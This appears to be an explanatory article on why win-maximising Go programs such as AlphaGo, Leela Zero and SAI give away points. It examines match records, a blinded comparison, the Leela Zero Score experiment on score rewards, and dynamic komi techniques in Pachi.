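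The winrate estimate depends on which mistakes occur in the self-play games used to train the value network. Suppose one of Black's groups has a hidden weakness that would cost 12 points. With that loss, Black would win by 9.5 points after move C but lose by 10.5 after move E. If White finds the weakness in 2% of self-play games, E loses those games, and the value network can learn to rate E two percentage points below C. If neither copy of the program ever finds it, both moves win every training game and get the same winrate. An opponent who does see the weakness can then win after E but not after C.

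So mitsun's reply holds for mistakes that self-play exposes, but Spight's objection still applies to blind spots that both copies share. Novack, on the other side of the debate, argued that humans keep points because they cannot calculate their chance of winning and need a good approximation. Spight replied that programs cannot calculate it either. Their estimates depend on assumptions about how both sides will play.

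David Wu, the author of KataGo, joined the discussion as lightvector and accepted part of each argument. He thought programs were almost certainly making real mistakes, because they gave up points without reading out the rest of the game to prove they could spare them. He said that Zen, a strong program of the time, and others had lost games by misjudging an area that did not matter at first, then giving away points elsewhere until it did. The slack moves alone did not lose those games, because a program that judged the position correctly would have kept the points once it needed them. Wu concluded that correcting the misjudgements would strengthen programs more than working on the endgame moves.

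Althofer's races suggest that when players are weak, indifference to the margin can lose them games as well as points. With 16 random games per move, Black won 9,557 of 10,000 races when White had five squares to go, but only 9,264 when White had six. The second race should have been easier, and perfect play wins both. With a stronger search of 64 random games per move, the difference almost disappeared, and Black won 10,000 and 9,991 races respectively.

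The insurance argument is weaker for safety trades, because keeping the points is itself risky. Taking B's extra 20 points would protect Black from some later mistakes, but would lower the chance of winning from 95% to 75%. Between C and E, taking the extra 20 points doesn't lower the chance of winning, so even a small chance of an unseen mistake is a reason to take them.

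## What do the games and measurements show?

The final score doesn't show why a win was narrow. The winner may have given up points for safety or because those points made no difference to its winrate, or the game may simply have been close. To tell these apart, an observer has to compare the move played with the alternatives in both points and winrate. Most accounts of AlphaGo's games provide only part of this information.

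### The half-point win over Ke Jie

On 23 May 2017, AlphaGo played White against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in Wuzhen, China. It won by half a point, the smallest possible margin. Ke finished seven points ahead on the board, but White's komi of 7.5 points exceeded his lead. Garlock (2017), in *AlphaGo prevails over Ke Jie 9P in first round of 3-game match*, reports that Michael Redmond, a professional player commentating on the game, thought AlphaGo was leading from fairly early on.

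DeepMind's founder Demis Hassabis explained the result at the press conference. VentureBeat quotes him as saying that AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, not the size of its win, and takes what it estimates to be "the most certain path to victory, with less risk". He was describing a program that gives up points for safety. AlphaGo may well have done that in this game, but the half-point margin alone can't show whether it did or was just indifferent to points, because either could have produced the same score.

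Caution alone can produce narrow wins, as a coin game from the mathematics magazine Chalkdust illustrates. On each of ten turns, the player flips up to ten coins, gaining a point for each head and losing one for each tail. The player wins by finishing with more than 5 points. The expected score is zero whatever the player does, but the chance of winning depends on the strategy. Flipping all 100 coins wins 31% of the time, while the best strategy wins 51%. A player using the best strategy flips many coins when behind and stops once the score reaches 6, so the wins are usually narrow. Because the average score is still zero, the losses must fall more than 11 points short of the 5-point mark on average.

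AlphaGo's other two games against Ke ended in resignation, as did all five against Lee Sedol the year before, so these games have no final margin. But DeepMind released some of the winrates, which are more useful than a margin for explaining a strange move.

### Weak moves against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo lost the fourth game against Lee after he played an unexpected move 78. NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis's account that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, when its value network still gave it a winrate of about 70%. The estimate did not collapse until move 87. AlphaGo had misjudged the position. It was not giving up points for safety, nor was it indifferent between moves, since a winrate of 70% can still separate good moves from bad ones.

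AlphaGo then played several very bad moves between moves 87 and 101. Mile Gu of Nanyang Technological University, quoted by 9to5Google, explained them as gambles by a losing program that would turn the game around unless the opponent found the exact reply.

But some of the moves didn't make sense as gambles, because, as players discussing the game online pointed out, they used up threats AlphaGo would have needed later. These moves look more like the error described earlier, in which averaging makes a hopeless threat seem slightly better than a quiet move.

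AlphaGo won the fifth game despite an exchange at move 58 that let one of its groups die. Fan Hui, who played AlphaGo in 2015, studied the program's data for DeepMind's commentary. In *Challenge Match*, he calls the exchange foolish for a player looking for the best move, but he found that the winrate had barely changed.

The game was still open, so the exchange shouldn't be mistaken for indifference. AlphaGo's winrate had been 56% at move 26 and only passed 70% at about move 68. If the exchange had seriously damaged White's position, an accurate value network should have shown a drop. Fan thinks White may have been compensated at the bottom of the board, where the dead stones made a new attack possible. He also thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game at once, so the exchange could still have been a mistake that the network failed to detect.

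A later part of the same game is a more likely example of AlphaGo giving up points for safety. By move 90, its winrate was 84%. When Lee began to reduce White's territory in the centre, AlphaGo did not defend it and eventually played a solid move at 100, which Fan took as a sign that it was optimistic about the result. The winrate rose to 86% by move 106 and 92% by move 144. At 84%, the risk of losing was still large enough to justify giving up points for safety. However, Fan doesn't estimate how many points a more ambitious move would have kept.

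### AlphaGo against itself

Fan, in *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, discusses three moves in one self-play game that seemed to lose points, and each has a different explanation.

White's move 126 definitely lost territory. Fan suggests that AlphaGo may tend towards clear positions, but still calls the move a mistake. Black's winrate was 56% after move 106 and 53% after move 133, so White was slightly behind in a close game. A player who is slightly behind has little reason to give up territory for safety, so the move doesn't show a safety trade. It also doesn't show indifference, because the winrate was far from the range where moves become hard to tell apart.

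Ten moves later, White again seemed to give points away, but the move was a good one. Fan studied it for several hours with the world champions Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang before they found its purpose, which was to leave Black worse off in a fight over the centre. White's winrate soon rose to 65%.

Fan calls Black's move 153 an absolute loss and attributes it to desperation. White's winrate was 80% by move 168, so this is an example of the weak moves a program plays when it is losing.

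Redmond has commented on many more of AlphaGo's games. He first studied Master, the version that won 60 online games in a row against top professionals in the winter of 2016–17. In American Go E-Journal's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017), he describes its "disturbing habit of losing several points in the endgame" and then winning by the smallest possible margin. Master more likely lost these points because the margin didn't affect its choice of moves than because it was playing safe. Few complications remain late in a game, so giving up several points can't make a win much safer.

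Redmond thought AlphaGo had changed dramatically by the time of the self-play games DeepMind released later, but half-point wins remained common. In American Go E-Journal's *Master/AlphaGo Commentaries* (2020), he announces that one wild game ends with "a half point difference of course". A viewer of his series says the winner typically leads by 1.5 or 2.5 points about 20 moves before the end, then plays enough weak moves to win by 0.5. According to this viewer, the weak moves neither make the win safer nor lose the game. If so, they are the clearest examples in AlphaGo's games of indifference to the margin of victory.

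Other half-point results can be explained simply by an even game. *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 4*, another of the journal's reports, quotes Redmond as saying that the territory was very close throughout. Even in the final fight, which threatened a huge Black group, correct play led to a half-point difference. Two equally strong players with a fair komi should often finish close together, even if both try to keep every point.

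A program can lose many points for reasons other than indifference to the margin. Redmond thought that the game in American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 10 (Part 2)* (2017) looked ready for a peaceful endgame at move 113, with White ahead. By move 121, White had given away about 20 points. But the headline mentions an unexpected trade and a battle between ten groups, so White did not simplify the game, and this is a poor example of giving up points for safety. White may have received something in return or misjudged the position. We would need the winrates and the alternative moves to tell which.

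Caution can also backfire when the estimated winrate is wrong. In one of Master's games against AlphaGo Zero, Redmond felt that Master was "closing up shop", as it had against human professionals when it estimated that it was winning. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), he wonders whether it had misread a 60-move sequence. If so, Master was making safety trades to protect a lead it did not have.

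Research on slack moves also relies on Antti Törmänen's *Invisible* (2017), a book of commentaries. According to Nordic Go Dojo's *Books by Antti*, it collects 73 of AlphaGo's games, including the match with Lee, Master's 60 online wins and the games against Ke. Morandin and colleagues cite moves 210 and 214 on page 252 as examples of suboptimal play, along with many of the book's other games that did not end in resignation. They attribute such moves to indifference.

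However, they don't name the game or give the winrates or the number of points lost. The two moves are therefore evidence that AlphaGo played suboptimally, but the reason it did so is an inference. A review of *Invisible* on a Go forum also calls most of the book's assessments of positions weak, and some of them only speculation about what AlphaGo might have thought. This criticism matters because calling a move slack requires an accurate count of what it lost.

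### A blinded comparison

In July 2019, Morandin and colleagues tested the claim that AlphaGo-style programs give points away. AlphaGo had not been released, so they used a strong Leela Zero network, which also plays only to win. They compared it with their own program, SAI, set to seek points when ahead.

Both programs played 200 games as White on a 9×9 board against the same opponent, a weaker SAI network. The researchers drew 20 games at random from each program's wins, shuffled all 40 and removed the names. Two strong amateurs, ranked 3 dan and 4 dan, separately estimated the final score of each game and noted whether the winner had played any suboptimal moves.

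| | Leela Zero | SAI seeking points |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 200 of 200 | 194 of 200 |
| Wins judged | 20 | 20 |
| Average margin | 6.3 points | 16.0 points |
| Average margin, reliable scores only | 6.0 points | 15.0 points |
| Wins free of suboptimal moves | 11 (55%) | 18 (90%) |

The difference in margins is unlikely to come from errors in scoring. The judges' estimates differed by 1.5 points on average, and by 0.8 points in the 32 games where both considered their scores reliable. Leaving out SAI's six losses also has little effect on its average margin. Even if it had lost each by 30 points, its average over all its games would be about 14.6 points (0.97 × 16.0 − 0.03 × 30).

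The result for suboptimal moves is less certain. Morandin and colleagues report p = 0.013, which means that if the two programs were equally likely to play such moves, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 1.3% of the time. They used a chi-squared test, which is only approximate for small counts. Fisher's exact test gives about 0.03. The observed difference is 35 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 10 to 60 points, so the true difference could be modest or very large.

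A game with one suboptimal move also counts the same as a game with ten. Hiding the names kept the judges from knowingly favouring one program, but they may still have missed some slack moves or objected to good ones, since even the losing network was stronger than a strong amateur.

More seriously, the two winners differed in more than their aim. Leela Zero and SAI had separate training runs, and SAI also learned from games with many different values of komi, including games that began in the middle of another game. Leela Zero may also have been the stronger player. If both programs had been equally likely to beat this opponent, a gap as wide as 200 wins to 194 would occur only about 3% of the time. So the blinded test alone can't show that SAI's aim caused its larger margins of victory.

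Another experiment by Morandin and colleagues helps to fill this gap. Three strong SAI networks each played the same weak opponent under both aims. As White, they won 97.2% of their games by an average of 7.5 points when playing only to win, and 96.5% by an average of 16.6 points when playing for points. The same networks played under both aims, so the change of aim accounts for the nine extra points. These margins are close to those in the blinded test, although here SAI estimated the scores itself.

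This comparison also helps to separate the two causes of slack moves. If the networks had mainly been giving up points for safety, they should have won noticeably fewer games when they played for points. Their win rate fell by 0.7 percentage points, which is within the range of chance for 600 games under each aim. Against this much weaker opponent, most of the points they had passed up seem to have added little or no safety, as one would expect from indifference to the margin.

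### The match with Oh Chimin

Giving a program a points handicap also tests whether it has points to spare. In May 2019, SAI played five games on a 9×9 board against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur whose rating was close to Fan Hui's. It played only to win. The first game was even, with a komi of 7.5. After each SAI win, the komi moved two points in Oh's favour. After a loss, the players would swap colours and keep the same handicap.

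The last column of the table adds these points back, to show what SAI's margin would have been with the normal komi.

| Game | SAI's colour | Points given up | Result for SAI | Margin at normal komi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | White | 0 | Won by 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | White | 2 | Won by resignation | About 6.5 |
| 3 | White | 4 | Won by resignation | Between 4 and 6 |
| 4 | White | 6 | Lost by resignation | Below 6 |
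| 5 | Black | 6 | Won by 1.5 | 7.5 |

The figure for game 2 relies on SAI's estimate that it was 4.5 points ahead when Oh resigned. The figure for game 3 relies on Oh's judgement that two more points would have won him the game.

If SAI could have won by at most 2.5 points, it would have lost by 1.5 with a four-point handicap and by 3.5 with a six-point handicap. Instead, it won with four and won one of its two games with six. This suggests that SAI could have won the first game by more but did not need to. In the later games, the handicap meant that it could no longer give up those extra points and still win. Morandin and colleagues also used SAI to analyse the first game and concluded that the program had probably begun to play suboptimal moves at move 20.

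They suspected the same in SAI's first game against the Japanese professional Hayashi Kozo that month. SAI's winrate rose to 86% after a move by Hayashi, and it won by only 1.5 points. But SAI won the second game by 6.5 points with the same aim, so playing only to win doesn't always produce a narrow margin.

Oh's mistakes are another possible explanation for the larger margins. In game 2, SAI's estimate of its own winrate was below 50% until Oh made a mistake on move 11. In game 3, he missed a sequence that would have won by 1.5 points. In game 5, one of his moves raised SAI's winrate from 33.8% to 64.7%, although SAI's analysis showed a line that would have won him the game by half a point. But in game 1, SAI's analysis found no significant mistake by Oh.

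That finding does not fit easily with SAI having wasted a large lead. SAI's networks estimate that fair komi on a 9×9 board is 7 points, so White starts an even game only about half a point ahead. To win by 2.5 points after giving some back, SAI must have gained more than two points from Oh's errors. Several small errors could have added up to that, but the match had only five games, and no two had the same conditions. The match supports the view that the first margin understated SAI's lead, but it doesn't show by how much.

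When a program is losing, the final margin can be misleadingly large. An interviewee in Lantz's *Go Lives* discusses a handicap match in which the Korean professional Shin Jinseo began one game about 18.5 points ahead of an AI and won by 11.5. Since Shin had lost only seven points of his lead, the interviewee suggested that he could have kept an even game close. But if the AI was playing only to win, a small loss counted the same as a large one, and some of its gambles may have added to Shin's margin.

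### How often do slack moves lose a won game?

A slack move matters to the result only if the program later needs the points it gave up. Leela Zero won all 200 of its games in the comparison with SAI, even though the judges found suboptimal moves in 9 of the 20 games they examined. With no losses in 200 games, it probably loses to that opponent less than 1.5% of the time, whether because of slack moves or for any other reason. But the opponent was much weaker and may have missed chances that an equal player would have taken.

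In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2024) built a set of Go endgame puzzles for which a solver can calculate the exact score and all the best moves, and tested KataGo on them. This identifies moves that give points away more exactly than human judgement does. However, KataGo's goal gives points a small weight, so its errors don't show how often a program trained only on wins and losses would give points away. Losing a point in a puzzle also doesn't show that the program would have lost a game.

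None of these studies measures how often slack moves lose won games. To measure this, researchers could take positions in which a program gave up points, play many games from each against an equally strong opponent, half starting with the slack move and half with the move that kept the points, and compare the win rates. The difference would probably be small, so the experiment would need many games. Reliably detecting a fall from 99% to 98% takes more than 2,000 games for each move, far more than the 40 games that the two amateurs judged.

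## What happens when the program is rewarded for points instead?

The most direct way to stop a program from giving points away would be to reward it for the margin of victory instead of for winning. The first Go programs that chose moves by playing random games aimed for points, but programmers had switched to counting wins by the time of AlphaGo. In 2022, Pasqualini and colleagues trained a program on points that otherwise learned much as AlphaGo Zero had. It was far weaker than a comparable program that learned from wins.

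### From average scores to counted wins

Bernd Brügmann's Gobble (1993), the first Go program based on random games, had no neural network or search tree. According to Bouzy and Helmstetter's *Monte-Carlo Go Developments*, it played many almost random games from the current position, scored each one, and rated every move by the average score of the games in which it occurred. Couëtoux, Müller and Teytaud write in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Go* that Gobble instead estimated each move's probability of winning. The first account is probably right, because Helmstetter wrote a program, Oleg, to reproduce Brügmann's experiments.

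Oleg also maximised the average score, as did Bouzy's program Olga, and neither played more cautiously when ahead or more boldly when behind. Since the programs aimed for points, Bouzy and Helmstetter judged them by points and left win percentages out of their results. For example, they report that Oleg gained 3.2 points per game when it played 100,000 random games per move instead of 10,000.

Scores give more statistical evidence per game than wins and losses do. Games between these programs on a 9×9 board had a standard deviation of about 15 points, so the average margin over 100 games has a standard error of 1.5 points. A program that is 3 points better on average has an expected margin two standard errors above zero. If the margins follow a normal distribution, the same program wins 58% of its games, which is only 1.6 standard errors above 50%. It would therefore take about 160 wins and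 losses to give as much evidence as 100 scores. Scores also help more than wins and losses when a program uses random games to tell apart two moves of similar strength.

In 2006, a program could maximise its score and still be competitive by the standards of the time. Rémi Coulom's Crazy Stone, one of the first programs to combine random games with a growing search tree, valued each simulated game by its score, as Coulom explains in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. It won an online tournament ahead of eight other programs, although Coulom thought luck was probably a main factor in so short an event. It also won 61% of its games against Indigo, a leading Monte Carlo program, but at most 36% against GNU Go, which relied on hand-written Go knowledge.

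By about 2013, the standard search, as Couëtoux and colleagues describe it, recorded how often the simulations through a move ended in a win. Many programmers reported that counting wins made their programs stronger, but a measured comparison from the time of the change is hard to find. Coulom did not test a version of Crazy Stone that counted wins. Pasqualini and colleagues looked into the related belief that AlphaGo's method fails if it learns from scores. They called it folklore and found no empirical or theoretical evidence for it in the literature.

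There is still good reason to expect that counting wins improves play, because an average score is sensitive to blunders that only a random player would make. Suppose Black can play a solid move that wins every random game by 1.5 points, or threaten a large group. A random opponent ignores the threat in one game out of ten and loses by 60.5 points. In the other nine games the threat fails and Black loses by 3.5. The threat averages 2.9 points (0.1 × 60.5 − 0.9 × 3.5), so a program that maximises the average score chooses it over the solid move. A program that counts wins compares 10% with 100% and plays the solid move. Such swings were common in practice. For most of a 9×9 game, the scores of Oleg's random games had a standard deviation of about 45 points.

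Optimistic scoring can cause similar problems. If Black's score in the random games includes territory that a good opponent would reduce, a program that aims for the highest score relies on points it will never get. Counting wins makes some of these errors harmless, because mistaking a 20-point lead for a 30-point lead doesn't change who wins. Neither argument applies directly to AlphaGo Zero, which doesn't play random games. Its value network learns from games between strong players, so it took a new experiment to find out whether rewarding points would still do harm.

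### The Leela Zero Score experiment

Pasqualini and colleagues modified Leela Zero so that its value network learned to predict the final score difference on a 9×9 board instead of a win or a loss. They divided the difference by 81 to keep it between −1 and +1, so a nine-point lead became 0.11. The search then compared moves by expected score instead of winrate. They called the modified program Leela Zero Score.

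The games used a komi of 7.5 points, but komi does not affect the choices of a program that maximises the score, because subtracting 7.5 from the expected score of every move leaves the moves in the same order. Such a program has no reason to play differently when it is half a point ahead than when it is half a point behind, although that one-point difference decides who wins.

The small board made the experiment practical. Pasqualini and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for self-play grows with the ninth power of the board's width, so a 9×9 game needs roughly 1/800 as much as a 19×19 game. In each training cycle, the program played 2,000 games against itself, and the researchers trained a new network on games from the last several cycles. As in AlphaGo Zero, the new network then had to win 55% of 400 games against the best one so far to replace it. This test counted wins rather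 than points because the aim was a network "good at winning through score maximization".

Whenever progress stalled, the researchers enlarged the network. It grew in four steps from 2 layers with 64 filters each to 12 layers with 256. The last step, after about 900,000 games, brought no real improvement. The researchers had decided in advance to stop if 40 cycles in a row produced no better network, and this happened after 1.4 million games.

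Ratings from the promotion matches alone greatly overstated the program's progress. They put one of the last networks at 4,720 Elo, with the initial random network at zero, but a rough comparison with SAI networks put it at only 2,950. Promotion-match ratings are too high because a network is promoted only after a good result, and some of those results are partly luck.

Fourteen Leela Zero Score networks from the run played 32 SAI networks of similar strength in 207 matches of 20 games each. Both programs used 400 visits per move, and SAI played only to win. Leela Zero Score was weaker than SAI throughout training, and after the first 200,000 games the gap stayed at about 1,500 Elo points. Under the Elo formula, the odds against Leela Zero Score would be 10^(1500/400) to 1, or about one win in 5,600 games.

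Nobody played 5,600 games to check this, and the opponents in these matches had ratings of no more than about 3,500. In a preliminary test, the best Leela Zero Score network played four SAI networks. Its even result against the third suggests a rating of about 3,000, which gives the predictions in the last column:

| Rating of SAI network | Games won by Leela Zero Score | Prediction for a rating of 3,000 |
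|---|---|---|
| About 2,000 | 98.5% | 99.7% |
| About 2,500 | 92.5% | 94.7% |
| About 3,000 | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| About 3,500 | 15.5% | 5.3% |

It won about three times as many games as predicted against the strongest of the four, but it lost every game against another SAI network rated 3,500. It also lost slightly more often than predicted to the two weakest. A program that gambles for points might well beat stronger opponents and lose to weaker ones more often than expected, although errors in the SAI networks' ratings could have the same effect. The figure of one game in 5,600 is therefore a rough extrapolation, but even a much smaller gap would leave SAI clearly stronger.

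### Fifteen games against a strong amateur

The best network also played 15 games against Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors. It used 400 search visits per move in ten games and 20,000 in the other five. Metta won 14 games. The program won only once, with the longer search, although it had reached a clearly better position several times.

Metta helped to build the program and could learn its habits from one game to the next, so the result is a poor measure of its general strength, but the games do show how it played. Pasqualini and colleagues describe its style as direct and aggressive. In balanced positions, it repeatedly tried to increase its score when it could have won narrowly, and it lost as a result. It also seemed to avoid sacrificing a few stones for a better final result, and it failed to anticipate its opponent's sacrifices.

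The overreaching looks like a consequence of the reward, but the trouble with sacrifices may have another cause. In their conclusions, Pasqualini and colleagues attribute an inability to give up points for better winning chances to training on scores. A program that maximises points should refuse that trade, but it should accept a sacrifice that leads to a better final score. Missing such a sacrifice suggests that the program had not learned to evaluate positions well.

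### Why an average score favours risk

One explanation for the program's weakness is that rare large wins can outweigh likely small ones when scores are averaged, as in the two-move example. This can happen when some moves' outcomes vary more than others', even if none of the results are extreme.

Suppose the final margin after a move follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability of winning is then

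p = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When μ is positive, a smaller σ makes a win more likely. When μ is negative, a larger σ does. The expected score is μ in either case, so a program that maximises it ignores σ completely.

| Move | Expected margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, when ahead | +5 | 5 | 84% |
| Sharp, when ahead | +6 | 20 | 62% |
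| Quiet, when behind | −5 | 5 | 16% |
| Sharp, when behind | −6 | 20 | 38% |

When ahead, the score-maximising program picks the sharp move and gives up 22 percentage points of winning chances to gain a single point. When behind, it picks the quiet move, again to gain a single point, and passes up its best chance of winning. A program that learns from wins makes the opposite choice both times. Because the score-maximising program chooses moves by points, it takes too much risk when ahead and too little when behind.

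But deliberate risk can hardly explain 14 losses in 15 games. For the risks to have gained points overall, the one win would have had to be by more points than all 14 losses combined. A player can win by at most 88.5 points on a 9×9 board, even as White with komi, so the losses could have averaged no more than about six points each. Losses that small are unlikely for a program that lost by overreaching. It probably overestimated how many points its attacks would gain. Self-play could have caused this error, because an unsound attack looks good as long as the opposing copy of the program can't refute it.

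### The point that decides the game

Pasqualini and colleagues also mention the argument that training on scores can be unstable because a single point can change the winner. It isn't obvious why this would cause instability, since the score is a smoother target for the value network than the win-lose result. If one intersection changes hands in a close game, the win-lose target jumps from +1 to −1, while the score target moves by only 2/81, or about 0.025.

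A more convincing version of the argument is that training on scores treats every point alike, although only the point that separates a loss from a win decides the game. Suppose half of all positions lead to a win by 0.5 points and the other half to a win by 30.5. One network predicts a loss by 0.5 in the close positions and the exact margin in the others. A second network predicts the exact margin in the close positions but a win by 27.5 in the others. The first has an average squared error of 0.5 and the second 4.5, so training on scores favours the first, even though it gets the winner wrong half the time and the second always gets it right.

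Training on wins would favour the second network, because it focuses learning on the boundary between winning and losing. This fits the finding that Leela Zero Score was prone to mistakes in close games. The 9×9 board may have made the problem worse, because with a komi of 7.5, good play by both sides ends in a win by about half a point, so one small error decides the game.

### A smaller scale for the same search

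Dividing the score by 81 may itself have weakened the program, apart from any effect of making points the goal. The search's exploration bonus doesn't depend on the reward, so if the differences in value between moves shrink, exploration and the policy network's first guess have more influence on the search.

Suppose one move is two points better than another, but the policy network gives it a probability of only 0.3, against 0.7 for the worse move. On the scale of Leela Zero Score, the difference in value is 2/81, or 0.025. In an even game where each point multiplies the odds of winning by 1.22, the same two points raise the winrate from 50% to 60%, a difference of about 0.20 on the scale from −1 to +1. With an exploration constant of 1 and 400 visits, the PUCT formula gives these shares:

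| | Difference in value | Visits to the better move | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score divided by 81 | 0.025 | 42% | The worse one |
| Win-lose value | 0.20 | 84% | The better one |

Both searches use exact values for the moves. The first plays the worse move because 400 visits are too few to overcome the policy's bias towards it at this scale. Training would then raise the policy's probability for the better move from 0.3 towards 0.42 instead of 0.84, so the program would also learn more slowly. An exploration constant about eight times smaller would remove the difference. Pasqualini and colleagues rescaled the score to leave as much of Leela Zero's search code as possible unchanged, and they don't report adjusting the constant.

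A points reward makes moves easier to tell apart than a win-lose reward does when the game is already decided. With a lead of 20 points on the same curve, two more points add only about 0.012 to the win-lose value but still add 0.025 on the score scale. This is why a points reward should prevent slack moves. But it makes moves harder to tell apart in close games, where a mistake can change the winner.

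The smaller scale also affects training. AlphaGo Zero adds the squared error of the value network to the error of the policy network. Forecasting an even result in a game that ends in a win gives a squared error of 1. On the score scale, a ten-point error gives a squared error of (10/81)², or about 0.015. If Leela Zero Score added the two errors with the same weights, large misjudgements of the score would have had little influence on the network, which shares most of its layers between the two tasks. This could also produce a program that attacks confidently and misjudges the outcome.

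Crazy Stone's search had avoided the problem because Coulom made the share of simulations depend on the difference between two moves' average scores divided by the uncertainty of those averages. This ratio is the same whether scores are measured in points or in fractions of the board. Researchers have since developed more general remedies. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) describes methods that rescale rewards as learning progresses, and others that use only the rank of an outcome, so that the raw size of the reward no longer matters. The paper's own version of self-play ranks outcomes, including by margin, without giving them numerical rewards. However, it was tested on only one sample game, and ranking outcomes is not the same as maximising the average score.

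### Other differences between the two programs

The experiment also lacks the natural control, a Leela Zero that learned from wins on the same 9×9 board with the same networks, number of visits and schedule. Pasqualini and colleagues instead used SAI, which they regard as close enough to AlphaGo Zero for this purpose. But SAI's network has two value outputs where Leela Zero has one, and SAI's training on many values of komi may account for some of its advantage.

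The training schedule could also have turned a slow start into a lasting disadvantage. The number of visits per move in self-play rose with the number of promoted networks, from 100 at the start to 850 after the 79th promotion. Fewer visits make the search weaker, which produces weaker games to learn from and makes the next promotion harder. The last of the 14 networks in the comparison was the 56th, so the run was still at 400 visits when it ended.

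Promoting networks by wins should have helped Leela Zero Score in the comparison with SAI, which also counted wins, because it screened out networks that gained points but lost games. But it could also reject a network that had become better at scoring points, which was what it was trained to do. Bouzy and Helmstetter judged their score-maximising programs by points, whereas the published results for Leela Zero Score are all wins and losses. Average margins might have made Leela Zero Score look somewhat better, but hardly good, since a program that loses every game to an opponent also has a negative average margin against it.

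Pasqualini and colleagues trained Leela Zero Score only once, while Morandin and colleagues had trained SAI twice on the same board. Bad luck in a single run could hardly explain a gap of 1,500 Elo points. An unsuitable exploration constant might explain much of it, and repeating the run with the same constant would give the same result. A better test would be to train several networks on scores, varying the exploration constant and the weight of the value error, and compare them with networks trained on wins in an otherwise identical set-up.

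No such test seems to have followed. The earlier KataGo and the later QZero both reward points, but they also keep a separate reward for winning, so their success is weak evidence about a reward made of points alone. It is also unclear how Leela Zero Score's result would carry over to the full board. Games on 19×19 leave more room to recover from the loss of a point or two, which should help a program that misjudges close positions. But dividing the score by 361 would shrink a two-point difference to 0.006, so a direct copy of the 9×9 set-up would need an even smaller exploration constant.

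## Can a program that learns from wins and losses aim for a larger margin?

Training on points alone produced a weak program. But a program can keep the win-lose reward and still play for points if it changes what counts as a win. Suppose Black's search adds ten points to White's komi. A win by less than ten points then counts as a loss, so the winrate becomes the chance of winning by more than ten. The extra komi exists only inside the program, and the real komi still decides the game.

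### Moving the line between winning and losing

In the earlier example, moves C, D and E won by 21.5, 11.5 and 1.5 points, and their winrates were so close that errors in the estimates decided which one the program played. With 15 extra points of komi, C still wins by 6.5 points, while D loses by 3.5 and E by 13.5. Their winrates are now far apart, so the program plays C without any change to the reward or to the way it compares moves.

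In a game that is still open, the same shift can make the program more likely to lose. If move A wins by 1.5 points with probability 0.95 and move B wins by 21.5 points with probability 0.75, five extra points of komi make all of A's wins count as losses. The program therefore plays B and, under the real komi, loses one game in four instead of one in twenty. Extra komi discourages slack moves, but it also discourages giving up points for safety, so its effect depends heavily on how much the program adds and when.

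A program that is behind can lower the score it counts as a win instead of raising it. If a handicap leaves White 30 points behind, every move has a winrate near zero. A virtual bonus of 30 points makes the game look even, so the search can again distinguish solid moves from bad ones. But a 20-point loss then also counts as a win, so the program has to remove the bonus before the game ends.

### Dynamic komi

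Programmers call this technique dynamic komi. Go players had long suggested it, but many programmers distrusted it because it deliberately puts wrong results into the search. Many Faces of Go and Aya used versions of it anyway. Althöfer (2012) also discusses manual komi adjustments.

In *MCTS with Information Sharing*, Baudiš (2011) compared several rules in his program Pachi, which evaluated positions with random simulations and no neural network. He tested them mainly in handicap games, because Black starts those with a large lead. A strong human giving a handicap tends to play patiently and wait for mistakes, whereas a program like Pachi tends to choose the move its simulations misjudge most, which the opponent can often refute easily.

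His simplest rule uses only the number of handicap stones and the move number m:

extra komi = 7 × stones × (1 − m/200)

With six handicap stones, a program playing Black starts with 42 extra points of komi against it. The extra falls to 21 points by move 100 and to zero by move 200, which leaves the real komi. This schedule is the same whatever happens on the board, so Baudiš also tried rules that set the komi based on the position.

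The score-based rule takes the average score E of recent simulations and adds a fraction r of it to the komi:

new komi = komi + r · E

If Black is ahead by 20 points on average and r is 0.5, White's komi rises by 10. The fraction shrinks as the game goes on, because late winrates are more reliable and there is less reason to distort the komi. Wu and colleagues later used

r = 1 / (1 + exp(8(m/361 − 0.45)))

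which is 0.97 at the start, 0.50 around move 162 and 0.13 at move 250. A 20-point lead would add about 19.5, 10 and 2.5 points at these stages.

The value-based rule adjusts the komi using the winrate at the root of the search, not the score. The program raises the komi against itself by one point if the winrate is above 50%, lowers it by one point if the winrate is below 45%, and otherwise leaves it alone. Pachi therefore plays much of a winning game as if it were slightly behind. This makes the displayed winrate a poor guide to who is winning, but the extra komi gives a rough estimate of the lead.

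Near the end of a game, this rule can make the extra komi jump back and forth. If Black is certain to win by eight points, seven extra points of komi give a winrate near 100% and nine give one near 0%, and no amount puts it between 45% and 50%. To prevent the jumping, Pachi stores the extra komi that pushed its winrate below 45% and never uses that much again. Baudiš also capped the bonus for a losing program at 30 points and removed it once the game was 95% complete, so that Pachi could detect a lost game and resign.

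Pachi adjusted the komi several times during the search for a single move, so the same averages mixed results from different komi values. Baudiš did not find this very harmful, and conjectures that search trees are resilient to such changes (Baudiš, 2011).

In handicap games, the value-based rule made Pachi stronger with either colour, while the schedule based on stones helped only when Pachi was Black. In even games, Pachi with the value-based rule beat Pachi without it 54% of the time at 3.6 minutes per game and 59% at 20 minutes. The score-based version won only 46% of its games against plain Pachi.

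The gain in even games is less certain than the gain with handicaps. Against a different program, GNU Go, Pachi won 27.3% of its even games without dynamic komi and 29.0% with the value-based rule, a difference well within the margin of error. A few months later, Baudiš and Gailly (2011), in *Pachi*, asked other researchers to avoid self-play experiments. They also reported "scaling problems" with the value-based rule and had replaced it with a schedule meant to keep the winrate between 80% and 85%.

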